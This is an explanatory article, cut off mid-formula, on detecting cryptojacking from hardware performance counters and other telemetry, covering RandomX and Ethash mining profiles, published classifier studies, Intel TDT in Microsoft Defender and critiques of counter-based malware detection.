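# Detecting illicit cryptocurrency mining from hardware telemetry, and whether the same methods could detect unauthorized AI inference

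## What is illicit mining, and what traces does it leave in a machine?

Cryptojacking is the mining of cryptocurrency on a machine without its owner's permission. The intruder keeps the coins, while the owner pays for the electricity and is left with a slower machine. MITRE ATT&CK's *Resource Hijacking* (2024), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, lists servers and cloud systems as common targets, since they have the most computing power to steal, though personal computers are also targeted. Defenders have to rely on detection because, according to the same entry, preventive controls do little against a technique that abuses ordinary system features.

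Much of the work on detection relies on telemetry, the measurements a machine reports about its own operation, such as load, power draw and temperature. Mining suits this approach unusually well because of the mathematics involved. A newer question is whether similar readings could reveal AI inference (running a trained neural network to produce outputs), another heavy use of stolen hardware. The answer depends partly on how much mining's detectability comes from features that AI inference lacks.

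### Proof of work

A cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin has no central bank, so its participants compete under a rule called proof of work to add the next block of payments to a shared ledger, and the winner earns new coins. A miner takes a candidate block, adds an arbitrary number (the nonce) and runs both through a hash function, which turns any input into a number of fixed length that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. The miner wins if the result is below a target, and otherwise changes the nonce and tries again. With 256-bit results and a target T, each attempt succeeds with probability T/2^256, so a win takes 2^256/T attempts on average. *State of the Art Proof-of-Work*, by the security auditor Trail of Bits, describes the target in terms of leading zeros, where each additional zero bit the network requires doubles the average number of attempts.

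A failed attempt brings the miner no closer to success, and a new round begins as soon as an attempt succeeds. Monero, the currency that matters most here, aims for a block every two minutes. According to its technical documentation, it resets the difficulty at every block based on the last 720 blocks. If more machines join, the difficulty rises. The miner's best policy is therefore always to repeat one calculation at full speed for as long as the machine stays on.

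### Why intruders mine Monero on ordinary processors

Bitcoin's hash function performs a fixed sequence of operations, so manufacturers can build a chip, called an ASIC, that does only that. A hijacked office computer can't compete with warehouses full of ASICs. Monero's developers set out to prevent ASICs from having this advantage, which made the coin attractive to people who mine on hijacked computers. Monero also hides the sender, recipient and amount of each payment. *Cryptominers’ Anatomy*, a guide by the security company Akamai, lists privacy and efficiency as the two requirements for an attacker's coin. Of the 14 groups, campaigns and malware families that MITRE ATT&CK lists as examples, six involve Monero or XMRig, an open-source program that mines it.

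Monero has used the RandomX algorithm since 30 November 2019. RandomX's design document starts from the fact that a central processing unit (CPU) accepts two kinds of input, data and code, while an ordinary hash function varies only the data. RandomX also varies the code, which makes a chip with one fixed sequence of operations useless. The designers chose CPUs over graphics processing units (GPUs) because CPUs are more widespread and because CPUs of different makes, unlike GPUs, have many instructions in common.

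The specification, of which Debian's *specs.md* is a copy, sets out the procedure. Somewhat simplified, it goes like this:

1. From a key, the miner builds a read-only dataset of 2,080 MiB (a little over two gigabytes). Monero takes the key from a recent block and changes it about every 2.8 days, so this step is rare.
2. The miner hashes the candidate block and its nonce into a seed, and uses the seed to fill a scratchpad, a working area of 2 MiB, with pseudorandom bytes.
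3. It generates a random program of 256 instructions. Any random string of eight bytes is a valid instruction, so generating a program only means filling a buffer.
4. It translates the program into the processor's own machine code and runs it in a loop, 2,048 times. Each pass reads and writes the scratchpad and fetches 64 bytes from a pseudorandom place in the dataset.
5. It hashes the contents of the registers (the processor's innermost storage) into a new seed, generates a new program from that, and carries on until it has run eight programs.
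6. It condenses the scratchpad and the registers into a 256-bit result, which it compares with the target.

The chain of eight programs deters miners from skipping programs that their hardware runs slowly. A miner cannot see the second program before finishing the first, so rejecting a later program wastes the work already done. The designers calculated that a machine that ran its preferred programs 50% faster, and rejected a quarter of all programs, would run at 44% of an honest miner's speed.

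The scratchpad fits in the processor's cache, the small fast memory on the chip, but the dataset is too large for it, so the miner also has to keep reading from main memory. The designers made one pass through the 256 instructions take about as long as one fetch from main memory, so that the processor could fetch the next piece of data while it calculated.

### The instructions change and the profile stays

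Because the program rewrites itself eight times per hash, security software that searches for a known sequence of instructions will not find one in the generated code. But the specification fixes the probability of each type of instruction, so the random programs all have a similar mix. On average, 46.9% of instructions are integer arithmetic, 36.7% are floating-point arithmetic (calculation with fractional numbers), 10.2% are control instructions, nearly all of them branches, and 6.2% are stores to memory.

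The mix of instructions is steady from one second to the next, even though single programs differ noticeably. A program of 256 instructions contains 120 integer instructions on average, with a standard deviation of √(256 × 0.469 × 0.531), or about 8. The designers measured 625 hashes a second on one thread of an AMD Ryzen 7 1700, an ordinary desktop processor, which comes to 5,000 programs a second. The average over those 5,000 programs has a standard deviation of 8/√5,000, or about 0.1. In readings taken once a second, the mix of instructions would therefore vary by only about a tenth of a percent.

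The same holds for the memory traffic, at an average of 504 bytes read and 256 written per pass, and for the branches, each of which jumps with a probability of 1 in 256. This steadiness applies to a single model of chip. Processor families translate the instructions differently, and other programs on the machine add noise, so real readings will vary more than these calculated figures suggest.

A more direct sign of RandomX mining is how often the program changes the processor's rounding mode, the rule for rounding floating-point results. On average, one in every 256 instructions does this, which comes to about ten million per second on a single thread running at 625 hashes a second. Other programs rarely change this setting, as engineers at the monitoring tool Pixie point out, and RandomX's main developer has published a small Windows program that looks for these changes. RandomX's developers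 write in its README that mining malware is "much easier to detect" under their algorithm. They had an interest in saying so, since critics of CPU mining worry about botnets, but the frequent rounding-mode changes support their claim.

*CryptoGuard* (2025), which describes a detection system for Linux cloud servers, acknowledges that miners can obscure their patterns, though this makes mining less efficient. RandomX, for example, has a light mode that needs only 256 MiB of memory instead of two gigabytes, because it recomputes pieces of the dataset as required. In RandomX's own benchmarks, light mode reduces the hash rate from 5,770 to 1,160 hashes a second on an Intel Core i9-9900K, and from 4,100 to 620 on the Ryzen. An illicit miner who uses light mode to hide the larger memory footprint therefore loses 80 to 85% of the proceeds.

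The profile can change if Monero changes its mining algorithm. The trade outlet CoinPro reports in *Monero Under Pressure* that Bitmain has brought out specialised Monero miners after all, and that the developers responded with RandomX 2.0 on 25 March 2026. Monero's documentation, which includes figures as recent as June 2026, still lists only the 2019 version as live. If Monero switches, anyone using a detector trained on the old version would need to check that it still works.

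### Ethash, a different kind of mining

Mining on GPUs looks different. The best-known algorithm for it was Ethash, which Ethereum used from 2015 until the network stopped using mining in September 2022, according to CoinCalculators' *Ethash Algorithm*. Smaller coins such as Ethereum Classic still use it. Ethash's designers also wanted to keep ASICs out, but they kept the sequence of operations fixed and relied on memory demands instead. According to Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *EIP-1057*, finding a nonce was meant to take a lot of memory and bandwidth.

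Ethash's official specification, the Ethereum Foundation's *ethereum.ethash*, requires 64 reads of 128 bytes per hash, from pseudorandom places in a dataset that began at 1 GiB and grew with the chain. Each four-byte word goes through one multiplication and one exclusive-or (a simple comparison of bits), which is half an operation per byte. RandomX executes 256 instructions for every 64 bytes it fetches from main memory, or four per byte. This rough comparison leaves out the hashing at the start and end of each attempt, but the bottleneck is still clear. A GPU can multiply far faster than it can fetch data, so Ethash is memory-bound, meaning that memory speed limits how fast it runs. *Ethash Kernel*, from the chipmaker Xilinx, describes a version that spreads the dataset over all 32 of the card's memory channels to get more bandwidth.

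Mining has no universal signature. RandomX on a CPU keeps the arithmetic units, caches and main memory all moderately busy in fixed proportions. Ethash on a GPU loads the memory heavily and leaves much of the arithmetic capacity idle, a pattern that also mattered for the mining limiter Nvidia later put in its graphics cards. A detector built to recognize one of these profiles may well miss the other.

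### Where the traces appear

A miner leaves evidence in at least six places:

- Performance counters are registers in a chip that count events, such as instructions completed or cache misses (requests for data that the cache does not hold). Software reads them at intervals and works out rates. They record how a program behaves and nothing about its data. Intel's detection technology works from them.
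- Power draw rises when mining starts and then stays up, since the algorithm keeps so many parts of the chip occupied.
- Heat follows power, with a delay, and the fans follow the heat.
- The operating system's list of processes will include the miner unless the intruder has tampered with it. MITRE ATT&CK describes long-running, processor-hungry programs under false names, which intruders often start through scheduled tasks or scripts. The load need not read 100%. The i9-9900K can run 16 threads at once, but in RandomX's benchmarks it mines best with 8, so a miner could take everything it wants while the load display stands near half.
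- Memory holds the dataset. Every Monero miner in the world derives it from the same key, so for 2.8 days at a time its contents are identical everywhere, and in principle a defender could compute a few pieces and search for them. A miner could counter this fairly cheaply by storing the dataset in scrambled form.
- Network connections are hard to avoid, because the miner has to receive new blocks to work on and send back its results. Most miners deal with a pool, a service that combines the work of many machines and shares out the reward. Connections to known pools are a classic sign, which intruders try to hide behind encrypted relays.

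GPU mining also leaves a trace in the magnetic field around the computer. *MagTracer* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) recognised mining from this field, using a sensor in contact with the machine.

Endpoint detection software records a computer's processes, files and connections and raises alarms on suspicious patterns. It routinely covers the software traces of mining, and some products now also use hardware readings.

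None of these traces indicates whether the owner agreed to the mining, because a hobbyist's miner and an intruder's miner produce the same counter readings and the same heat. This is rarely a problem for people defending an office or hospital network, where nobody has permission to mine and any miner they find is therefore unauthorized. But when the owner also runs the same kind of computation for legitimate purposes, detecting it is not enough to establish misuse.

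### How to score a detector

Three figures describe how well a detector works. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. Recall is the share of real cases that raise an alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that raise one.

Suppose a company has 10,000 machines and 20 of them are secretly mining. A detector flags 18 of the 20, so its recall is 90%. It also flags 1% of the 9,980 clean machines, which makes about 100 false alarms. Only 18 of the 118 alarms are correct, so its precision is 15%. The security team will spend most of its time investigating clean machines, even with a false-positive rate of only 1%. In a laboratory test with equal numbers of mining and clean machines, the same detector would have a precision of 99%. To reach 90% precision in the company with the same recall, it could raise only two false alarms among the 9,980 clean machines,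 a false-positive rate of 0.02%.

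## How do processor performance counters reveal a miner?

Mining repeats the same work steadily, so the event rates recorded by the performance counters barely change. To detect mining from these rates, a developer first chooses which events to count. The detection software then samples the counts at intervals, condenses them into features, compares these with the features of known miners, and acts on the result.

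### Choosing the events

A counter can count many kinds of events, but only one at a time. Software selects the event by writing a code into a control register, and the chip then adds one to the counter whenever that event occurs. *A Survey of Cyber Security Countermeasures Using Hardware Performance Counters* (Foreman, 2018) lists the events that security researchers commonly use, including clock cycles, completed instructions, branches, mispredicted branches, and loads, stores and misses at several levels of the cache.

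A chip has far fewer counters than countable events. Software therefore cannot monitor all events at once, according to *R5Detect* (2024), which describes attack detection on open RISC-V processors. When there are too few counters, the Linux profiling tool perf rotates events through them and scales up the partial counts, so the results are estimates. A detector that must run all day on ordinary computers is better off counting a few well-chosen events.

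The mining algorithm determines which events are worth assigning to a counter register. Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, point out that mining Bitcoin mainly loads the processor, while mining Monero mainly loads the memory. In their recordings, Litecoin mining produced erratic cache misses, and a Skype call stood out for its context switches (the operating system's changes from one running program to another). For RandomX, fetches from main memory and wrongly predicted branches seem worth counting, because the specification fixes how often both occur. Changes of the rounding mode would be even more distinctive, but Foreman's list has no event for them.

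Lachtar, Abu Elkhail and colleagues propose small additions to the processor that track instructions common in hash algorithms. They report a negligible slowdown on programs from SPEC 2006, a standard set of processor benchmarks. Their method requires new processors, so it can't help with existing machines. It may also work less well for RandomX than for older algorithms, because a RandomX miner spends most of its time on randomly generated arithmetic and comparatively little on conventional hashing.

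### Sampling the counts

Gangwal and colleagues read the counters ten times a second. Foreman describes detectors that sample every 1, 10 or 100 milliseconds to catch other kinds of attack. Very short intervals help detect very brief attacks, but a detector has plenty of time to find a miner that stays on a machine for weeks.

Alternatively, software can set the counter's starting value so that it overflows after, say, a billion events. The overflow interrupts the processor, and the detection software doesn't need to run until then.

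The counts can cover a whole processor core or a single process. Counting by process separates the miner's readings from the browser's, which makes the pattern much clearer, but a computer may have hundreds of processes. Gangwal and colleagues suggest sampling those that use the most resources, on the reasonable assumption that a miner will be among them.

Getting access to the counters is a harder problem. *Dynamic Graph-based Fingerprinting of In-browser Cryptomining* (2025) lists the need for administrator privileges among the drawbacks of detectors that read performance counters. Gangwal and colleagues did not need these privileges, but they were profiling programs they had started themselves, whereas a defender has to monitor other users' processes. The counters may not be available on rented virtual machines. Foreman writes that cloud providers can pass them through to customers but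 usually leave this option off. This is a considerable gap because cloud systems are among intruders' favourite targets.

### From raw counts to features

A raw count depends on how fast the chip runs and how much processor time a program gets. Dividing one count by another removes much of this dependence. Instructions per cycle measures how much work the processor completes in each clock tick, and cache misses per thousand instructions measures how heavily the program relies on main memory.

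In the following illustrative example, one thread mines with RandomX at 625 hashes a second on a 3 GHz processor, and the software reads the counters every tenth of a second. Each hash takes 8 programs of 2,048 passes, so one reading covers about 1.02 million passes. Every pass fetches data from main memory once, which should add about one cache miss. A pass also contains about 25 branches, each with a 1 in 256 chance of jumping, so a processor that always predicts "no jump" will be wrong about 100,000 times per reading. The 450 million instructions in the miner's column are an assumption, and the figures for the other two programs are invented.

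| In one reading of 0.1 seconds | Miner | Video encoder | Web browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles | 300 million | 300 million | 90 million |
| Instructions completed | 450 million | 660 million | 72 million |
| Cache misses | 1.0 million | 0.2 million | 0.36 million |
| Wrongly predicted branches | 0.1 million | 2.0 million | 0.72 million |
| **Instructions per cycle** | 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| **Cache misses per 1,000 instructions** | 2.2 | 0.3 | 5.0 |
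| **Wrong predictions per 1,000 instructions** | 0.2 | 3.0 | 10.0 |

The miner and the encoder both keep the processor fully occupied, so a load display would not distinguish them. The ratios easily do, because the miner accesses main memory about seven times as often per instruction as the encoder, and the processor almost never mispredicts the miner's branches.

A single reading could still mislead, since many programs briefly pass through an instruction rate of 1.5. The software therefore collects, for example, 50 readings over five seconds and also calculates how much they vary. The miner's rate might vary by 0.02 around its average, while the encoder's might vary by 0.3 as the film changes from still scenes to busy ones. For these three programs, a handwritten rule would be enough. It would raise an alarm if the average instruction rate is between 1.4 and 1.6, the cache misses are between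 2.0 and 2.4, and the instruction rate varies by less than 0.05.

Ratios also help detect a throttled miner. If an intruder runs the miner only half the time, its cycles and instructions both fall by half, so it still completes 1.5 instructions per cycle.

### Training a classifier

With dozens of events and many possible programs, nobody can write such rules by hand. Gangwal and colleagues left the task to machine learning, in one of the most fully documented tests of counter-based mining detection. They used two Linux laptops, one with an Intel Core i7-7500U and the other with a Core i7-8550U. On each they ran miners for 11 currencies, including Bitcoin, Ethereum, Litecoin, Zcash and Monero, and 11 ordinary tasks. The ordinary tasks were deliberately demanding:

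- 3D rendering, video encoding and unpacking archives;
- two molecular-dynamics programs, a chess-style placement puzzle and a machine-learning program;
- a Netflix film, a Skype call and the game Team Fortress 2;
- a stress test that loads the processor, memory and disk together.

The researchers recorded each program 50 times for 30 seconds, skipping its start-up phase and restarting the computer between recordings. This gave 1,100 samples per laptop, each with 300 readings of 28 events. Four of those events, such as page faults, come from the operating system rather than the chip's counters.

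Gangwal and colleagues summarized the 300 readings of each event with 12 statistics, including averages, quantiles, variance and skewness, instead of forming ratios. This gave 336 numbers per sample. After putting these on a common scale and selecting the most informative, they trained a random forest and a support vector machine on 90% of the samples and tested them on the other 10%. They repeated the whole procedure ten times with different splits. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests, such as whether the average number of cache misses exceeds some value. A support vector machine looks for the boundary that separates the two groups by the widest margin.

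The random forest had a precision and recall of 100% on the first laptop and 99.9% on the second. The support vector machine scored 99.9% on the first laptop, and had a precision of 99.1% and a recall of 99.0% on the second. Five-second samples worked about as well as thirty-second ones. The random forest also identified which of the 11 currencies a miner was working on, with about 99% accuracy.

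Intruders can choose among several mining programs for the same coin, so Gangwal and colleagues also trained the classifier on one Bitcoin miner and tested it on another. Accuracy across all 22 tasks, including Bitcoin mining, stayed at about 99.7% or above. If Bitcoin made up its usual share of the test samples, missing every Bitcoin sample would have lowered accuracy to about 95%, so the classifier must have caught nearly all of them. This fits the theory, since every Bitcoin mining program has to perform the same hash calculation.

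### How much the near-perfect scores prove

One experiment by Gangwal and colleagues suggests that their test was easy. Their classifier still performed well when they kept only the least informative 40% of the features. A more natural reading of this result is that the miners differed from the ordinary tasks in nearly every respect, so almost any set of measurements would have separated them. Gangwal and colleagues took it as support for their selection of features.

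Load may explain some of that difference. Every miner was set to use all available processor threads, while playing a Netflix film does not use them all, and raw counts rise with the number of busy threads. But load can't explain all of it, because the stress test and the scientific programs also work a processor hard, and the classifier almost never confused them with mining.

A more serious limitation is that each ordinary program appeared in both the training and the test samples. The experiment shows that the classifier can recognize new recordings of the 11 ordinary programs it was trained on, but an office computer will run hundreds of others. *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection* (Chakravorty and Elsayed, 2026) shows how much this kind of split can inflate a classifier's score. Chakravorty and Elsayed used general records of network attacks because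 they found no public dataset of cloud mining. Their models scored above 99.5% when they divided the data at random, but only 77 to 80% on a test set that included types of attack missing from the training data.

The sample is also small. With 550 innocent recordings per laptop, even zero false positives would not show that the false-positive rate was as low as the 0.02% that the company in the earlier example needed.

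The Monero miner in the experiment ran CryptoNight, which RandomX replaced about two months after the paper appeared. The Monero result is therefore weak evidence about the miners that intruders use today, although RandomX's fixed mix of instructions gives good reason to expect that the method would work on them too. Gangwal and colleagues argue that defenders have enough warning of a new algorithm, because it has to be public before anyone can mine with it, and they can record its profile in the meantime. That is a fair point about algorithms, but defenders still have to do more training after each change.

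A profile recorded on one laptop worked on another with the same processor model but was useless on a laptop with a different model, even though the two chips came from the same manufacturer and adjacent generations. A commercial detector would therefore need training data for every processor family it covers, or features that vary less from chip to chip. Gangwal and colleagues consider collecting this data manageable, since manufacturers release only a limited number of models. It would be a large project for a university group, but a company with software on hundreds of millions of computers is much better placed to do it.

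Other academic detectors use a broader range of readings. *Dynamic Graph-based Fingerprinting of In-browser Cryptomining* mentions one by Gomes and Correia that classifies programs by their processor usage, and another, DeCrypto Pro, that combines processor, memory and disk measurements. A processor's own counters do not record disk activity, so a detector like DeCrypto Pro depends partly on figures from the operating system. Gangwal and colleagues warn that relying on processor load alone leads to both false alarms and missed miners. They also cite MineGuard, an earlier detector for cloud infrastructure.

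### Intel's technology in Microsoft Defender

On 26 April 2021, Microsoft announced that Defender for Endpoint, its security product for organizations, would detect miners using Intel Threat Detection Technology (TDT), which reads processor performance counters. Intel said nearly a billion PCs could run TDT.

TDT takes its data from the performance monitoring unit, the part of an Intel processor that contains the counters. According to Microsoft, the unit triggers a signal once the repeated calculations pass a usage threshold, and a machine learning layer then checks the signal for signs of mining. The threshold may well be a counter overflow of the kind described above, but Microsoft does not specify this.

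The two-stage design is a common way to save computation. Foreman describes a similar one in ANVIL, a Linux program that guards against rowhammer, an attack that corrupts memory by repeatedly reading neighbouring cells. ANVIL only counts cache misses until they exceed a limit, then starts the more demanding work of recording which addresses the misses involve.

In their announcements, neither Microsoft nor Intel named the events that TDT counts, the sampling interval or the type of classifier, so outsiders can't rebuild the detector from them. Gangwal and colleagues published the data and code for their detector, so outsiders could rebuild that one.

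The classifier runs on the user's own computer. In 2021 Microsoft was still planning to move the classifier's calculations to the integrated GPU, the graphics processor built into the same chip as the CPU, so that constant monitoring would not slow down other programs. Microsoft's documentation now describes this offloading as part of the mining detector. Intel says detection work can also run on the neural processing unit, a small accelerator in newer laptops.

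TDT only sends a detection signal to the security software, which handles the response. Defender can block the miner, notify the user and alert the organization's security team. It logs the detection under event number 1116, its usual number for malware, so an administrator can't tell from the number alone whether the counters contributed.

The extra signal could be useful against two kinds of concealment. An intruder may run the miner inside a virtual machine on the victim's PC, where security software outside the virtual machine cannot easily inspect its files. The miner still has to use the physical processor, so the counters register its activity, and according to Microsoft, Defender can then shut down the virtual machine or report it. Intruders also hide miners in programs that belong to Windows, because the names of those programs arouse no suspicion. Microsoft's *Hardware-based threat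 defense against increasingly complex cryptojackers* (2022) describes this practice as increasingly common. In these cases, Microsoft uses TDT to identify the miner by its computation and Defender's monitoring of program behaviour to block it.

### Which machines it covers

Microsoft and Intel disagree about the oldest processors that support mining detection. Microsoft says support starts with the sixth generation of Intel Core, from about 2015. Intel writes in a footnote to its announcement that the sixth generation brought only faster memory scanning, and that detection of mining and ransomware came with the tenth. Neither company explains the difference. Perhaps Microsoft found that the older counters were good enough, but an organization with eighth-generation laptops can't tell from these statements whether they support detection.

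Microsoft lists Windows 10 and 11 as the supported systems and excludes Windows Server, processors designated for servers, and PCs with Intel's Xeon chips. It also excludes virtual machines that run inside other virtual machines. Computers with AMD processors can't use TDT because it is Intel's technology. The best-known commercial detector based on counters therefore protects desktops and laptops but not servers or cloud systems.

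Intel also supplies TDT to other security companies, including CrowdStrike, Trend Micro and ESET, but in describing these partnerships it mentions mining detection only for Defender. CrowdStrike, for example, uses TDT to scan memory faster and look for suspicious jumps in a program's execution.

### What outside tests have measured

Microsoft states that disguising a program's code does not affect TDT. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1496 Resource Hijacking Mappings*, part of a project that links security products to the attacks in MITRE's catalogue, likewise states that TDT can detect malware whatever its programming language, delivery method or obfuscation. The reasoning is sound, because encrypting or rearranging a file changes what a scanner finds on the disk but not the calculation the processor eventually has to perform. But the mapping only describes what the product is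 for. Intel advertises its hardware security as "validated" against MITRE's framework, which could easily lead buyers to think someone had measured how many miners TDT catches.

No independent test of TDT's error rate on mining appears to be public. Microsoft's documentation names one campaign that TDT helped to stop, in which YouTube videos about pirated software led viewers to a malware package that included the Monero miner XMRig. According to IT Brew's *Crypto crash hasn’t stopped cryptojackers from evolving, Microsoft says* (2022), Microsoft also reported that Defender was finding miners that exploit legitimate Windows programs on more than 200,000 devices a day. That total comes from all of Defender's sensors, and Microsoft did not give TDT's share. A separate count for TDT would still not show how many miners it had missed or how many of its alarms were false.

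The closest thing to an outside measurement is a test involving ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. Intel commissioned the test from the British testing company SE Labs, which published the results in *Enterprise Advanced Security (Ransomware)* (2023). The testers attacked Intel and AMD laptops with original and disguised versions of ransomware from nine families.

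| Set-up | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Intel laptop, TDT and endpoint software | 131 of 135 (97%) |
| Intel laptop, TDT with endpoint software inactive | 121 of 135 (90%) |
| Intel laptop, TDT with no endpoint software installed | 76 of 82 (93%) |
| AMD laptops, endpoint software alone | 98 of 135 (73%) |

The third test used fewer attacks because, with no endpoint software in place, the ransomware damaged some machines beyond recovery. Intel quotes the difference between 73% and 97% as the benefit of adding TDT. SE Labs calculated the same benefit but also stressed how much the two methods overlap, since TDT alone caught most of the attacks that the combination did.

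With the endpoint software inactive, TDT detected 44 of 50 original samples and 77 of 85 disguised ones, or about nine in ten of each. This is evidence that a commercial detector can recognize malware from counters even when its files look unfamiliar. Mining might be even easier to detect, because it is steadier and lasts much longer than encrypting a disk.

The test provides much weaker evidence about false alarms. TDT raised none, but SE Labs tried only 25 legitimate applications. A detector with a 5% false-positive rate, which is far too high for office use, would have a better than one in four chance of raising no false alarms on 25 applications. The likely false alarms also differ between ransomware and mining. A ransomware detector might flag backup or disk-encryption software, while a mining detector might flag scientific computing, rendering or any other program that calculates intensively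 for hours.

### Whether Defender still uses it

Microsoft describes when TDT is active differently in two places. In its documentation on hardware acceleration, it writes that mining detection is on by default whenever Defender Antivirus is running. In *Defender CSP*, the reference for administrators who manage Defender's settings remotely, it writes that the default depends on its security updates and that it will switch TDT on "if there is a known threat". Under the second description, Microsoft could leave the detector idle on most machines until it learned of a relevant campaign.

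Administrators used to be able to turn Intel TDT on or off in Defender with a setting called IntelTDTEnabled. Patch My PC, a company that sells update management software, found that the setting stopped working after a Defender update. Trying to change it produced a message that it was deprecated, and its default value now appeared to be "false". Microsoft's reference still listed the setting as valid.

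The detector itself is probably still part of Defender. Patch My PC found that Defender's main program file still contained the code that starts TDT, reads the processor's details and prepares to handle its telemetry. The company found no notice from Microsoft or Intel withdrawing the technology, and Intel's product page still lists mining detection among the features that Defender uses. Microsoft seems to have kept control of the detector for itself, leaving administrators no supported setting to force it on.

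## How far can an alarm based on counters be trusted?

A detector can raise a false alarm because the counts are wrong, or because a legitimate program computes in much the same way as a miner. Researchers have criticized counter-based security on both grounds. Careful measurement can remove many of the false alarms caused by wrong counts, but few of those caused by programs that resemble miners.

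### Errors in the counts

*The Challenges, Pitfalls, and Perils of Using Hardware Performance Counters for Security* (Das, Werner and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 41 security papers that relied on counters. All 41 recommended using them. Only four acknowledged that counts can differ between identical runs of the same program, and none tried to correct for it. People who use counters for their original purpose, in fields such as performance analysis and high-performance computing, seem warier. More than 45% of the papers Das and colleagues examined from those fields did not recommend counters.

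Counts vary because the operating system interrupts programs at unpredictable moments, other programs compete for the cache, and memory layout changes from run to run. Counters also overcount some events. Das and colleagues ran small handwritten programs whose instruction counts they knew exactly. One should have completed 2,000,007 instructions, but the counter showed 2,000,253. The surplus matched the number of page faults, which occur when a program touches memory that the operating system has not yet supplied.

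An error of 246 in two million is harmless for some purposes, but it can defeat a detector that relies on small counts. One attack that Das and colleagues studied strings together pieces of code already in memory and takes only 27 instructions. A published detector checks for six wrongly predicted returns within 18 instructions, so a handful of extra counts can hide the attack. Reading the counter more often reduced the detection rate, because each reading interrupts the processor and adds to the count. The rate fell from 19% with one reading per six wrong predictions to zero with one reading for each.

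A miner's surplus is very small by comparison. In the earlier example, one thread of RandomX completed 450 million instructions in a tenth of a second. Its dataset fills about 532,000 memory pages of the usual size. Even if every page caused a page fault within a single second, the surplus would be about 0.01% of that second's instructions. The dataset then stays in memory for days, so the faults would rarely recur.

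Contamination by other programs is a more serious problem. A counter belongs to a processor core and counts events from every program that runs there. To measure one process, software has to save its counts whenever the operating system switches to another process, and restore them when it switches back. Das and colleagues found that several published detectors only checked which process was running at the moment of each reading. The operating system switched away from one malware sample 11,735 times in a minute, which by their estimate left about 15% of its data contaminated or incomplete.

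To measure the effect, they recorded 313 malware samples and a set of everyday programs, including Firefox and Adobe Reader, on a computer they kept more than 60% busy. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision and recall. Handling the switches properly raised the score for separating malware from ordinary programs only from 87% to 89%. One classifier improved more, from about 75% to 82%, on the harder task of identifying which of 14 malware families a sample belonged to or whether it was Internet Explorer.

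Contamination could hide even a perfectly steady miner. Suppose the miner from the earlier example shares a core with the web browser, and each reading covers 300 million clock cycles, of which the browser takes 90 million and the miner takes the other 210 million.

| In one reading of 0.1 seconds | Miner alone | Miner and browser together |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions per cycle | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Cache misses per 1,000 instructions | 2.2 | 2.7 |
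| Wrong predictions per 1,000 instructions | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The instruction rate and cache misses now both fall outside the limits of that example's handwritten rule, so the rule would miss this miner. Counting per process solves this, and standard tools such as Linux's perf can do it. A detector that reads whole cores to save effort would need training data from busy machines.

Rotating many events through a few counters adds another error. *BayesPerf* (Banerjee and Kalbarczyk, 2021) reports an average error of 58% when 35 events took turns on an Intel processor. Its statistical correction, which uses known relationships between events, reduced the average error in its tests from 40.1% to 7.6%. The error is probably smaller for a miner than for most programs, because the software must estimate what happened while an event had no counter, and those estimates are usually good when a program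 runs steadily, as a miner does. That may be why Gangwal and colleagues got nearly perfect scores with 24 chip events, far more than a laptop processor can count at once.

### A test on 1,924 programs

In *Hardware Performance Counters Can Detect Malware: Myth or Fact?*, Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2018) concluded that the claim was a myth. They collected 962 malicious programs from 35 families and 962 ordinary ones, and ran them on physical computers with AMD processors and Windows 7. They ran each program 32 times, for a minute each time, and read the counters 1,000 times a second. To imitate a user, a script sent random keystrokes and mouse clicks to ordinary programs that had a window. The processor offered 130 events but could count only six at once, so the researchers chose six events and trained six types of classifier on the counts.

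Each classifier was tested in two ways. The first test split the recordings at random into training and test sets, so a classifier had usually been trained on other recordings of the program it was classifying. The second split them by program, so every program in the test set was new to the classifier. A random forest did best in both tests, with F1 scores of 84.8% and 81.3%. On new programs, its precision was 84.4% and its recall 78.4%.

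With equal numbers of malicious and ordinary recordings, those two figures imply a false-positive rate of about 14.5%. A standard Windows 7 installation has 1,323 executable files, so the detector would flag about 190 of them. (Zhou and colleagues give 198, because they treat the share of alarms that are wrong as if it were the share of innocent files that raise one.)

Over 1,000 repetitions of the whole procedure, the gap between the two tests almost vanished. The random forest averaged 83.8% when the recordings were divided at random and 83.6% when it was tested only on programs left out of training. Unfamiliar programs therefore explain little of the poor result, since the classifiers were mediocre even on programs in their training data.

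Zhou and colleagues think this should have been expected. Ransomware and careful users both encrypt files, and the difference is who holds the key, which counters can't measure. They argue that earlier successes came from small samples and unrealistic set-ups, such as testing on programs from the training data. In a 2021 follow-up, *A Cautionary Tale about Detecting Malware Using Hardware Performance Counters*, Zhou, Gupta and colleagues wrote that many researchers had since avoided these mistakes.

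The researchers' own experiment also has weaknesses. They chose the six events by recording seven ordinary office programs and keeping the events whose readings they could compress with the least loss, without checking whether those events differ between malware and other software. The six included system management interrupts and a little-used instruction that identifies the processor, but not completed instructions or mispredicted branches. The researchers also cut the malware off from the internet while leaving the ordinary programs connected. They report that the malware still worked, but samples that wait for commands from a server may have done very little. Better events and more active malware might have raised the scores, though probably not enough to bring the 14.5% false-positive rate down to an acceptable level.

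### Is mining an easier target?

The argument about encryption keys doesn't apply to mining in the same way, because mining is defined by a calculation, while malware is defined by its purpose and includes programs as different as ransomware and password stealers. Any program that computes RandomX hashes is mining, and it has to keep computing them for hours to earn anything.

Das and colleagues write that variations of 1 to 5% can spoil a security classifier, but such noise also matters less here. In the earlier example, the miner's rate of cache misses differed from those of the other two programs by more than a factor of two. A constant error of 5% would still leave the miner inside the limits for its instruction rate and its cache misses. An error that fluctuated by 5% between readings would violate the third condition, that the instruction rate vary by less than 0.05, so the developer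 would have to relax that limit or average over longer intervals.

Another defence of counters is that some of them are exact. Pott, Wilke and colleagues (2026), in *HPCCFA*, found 17 events on one RISC-V processor, completed instructions among them, that give the same count every time the same code runs. They used such events to check whether an attacker had diverted a program from its proper course. Their software works out from the program's code how much each block of instructions should add to each counter. At certain points it takes readings and looks for a permitted route that could have produced them:

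m = p + x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + … + xₙvₙ

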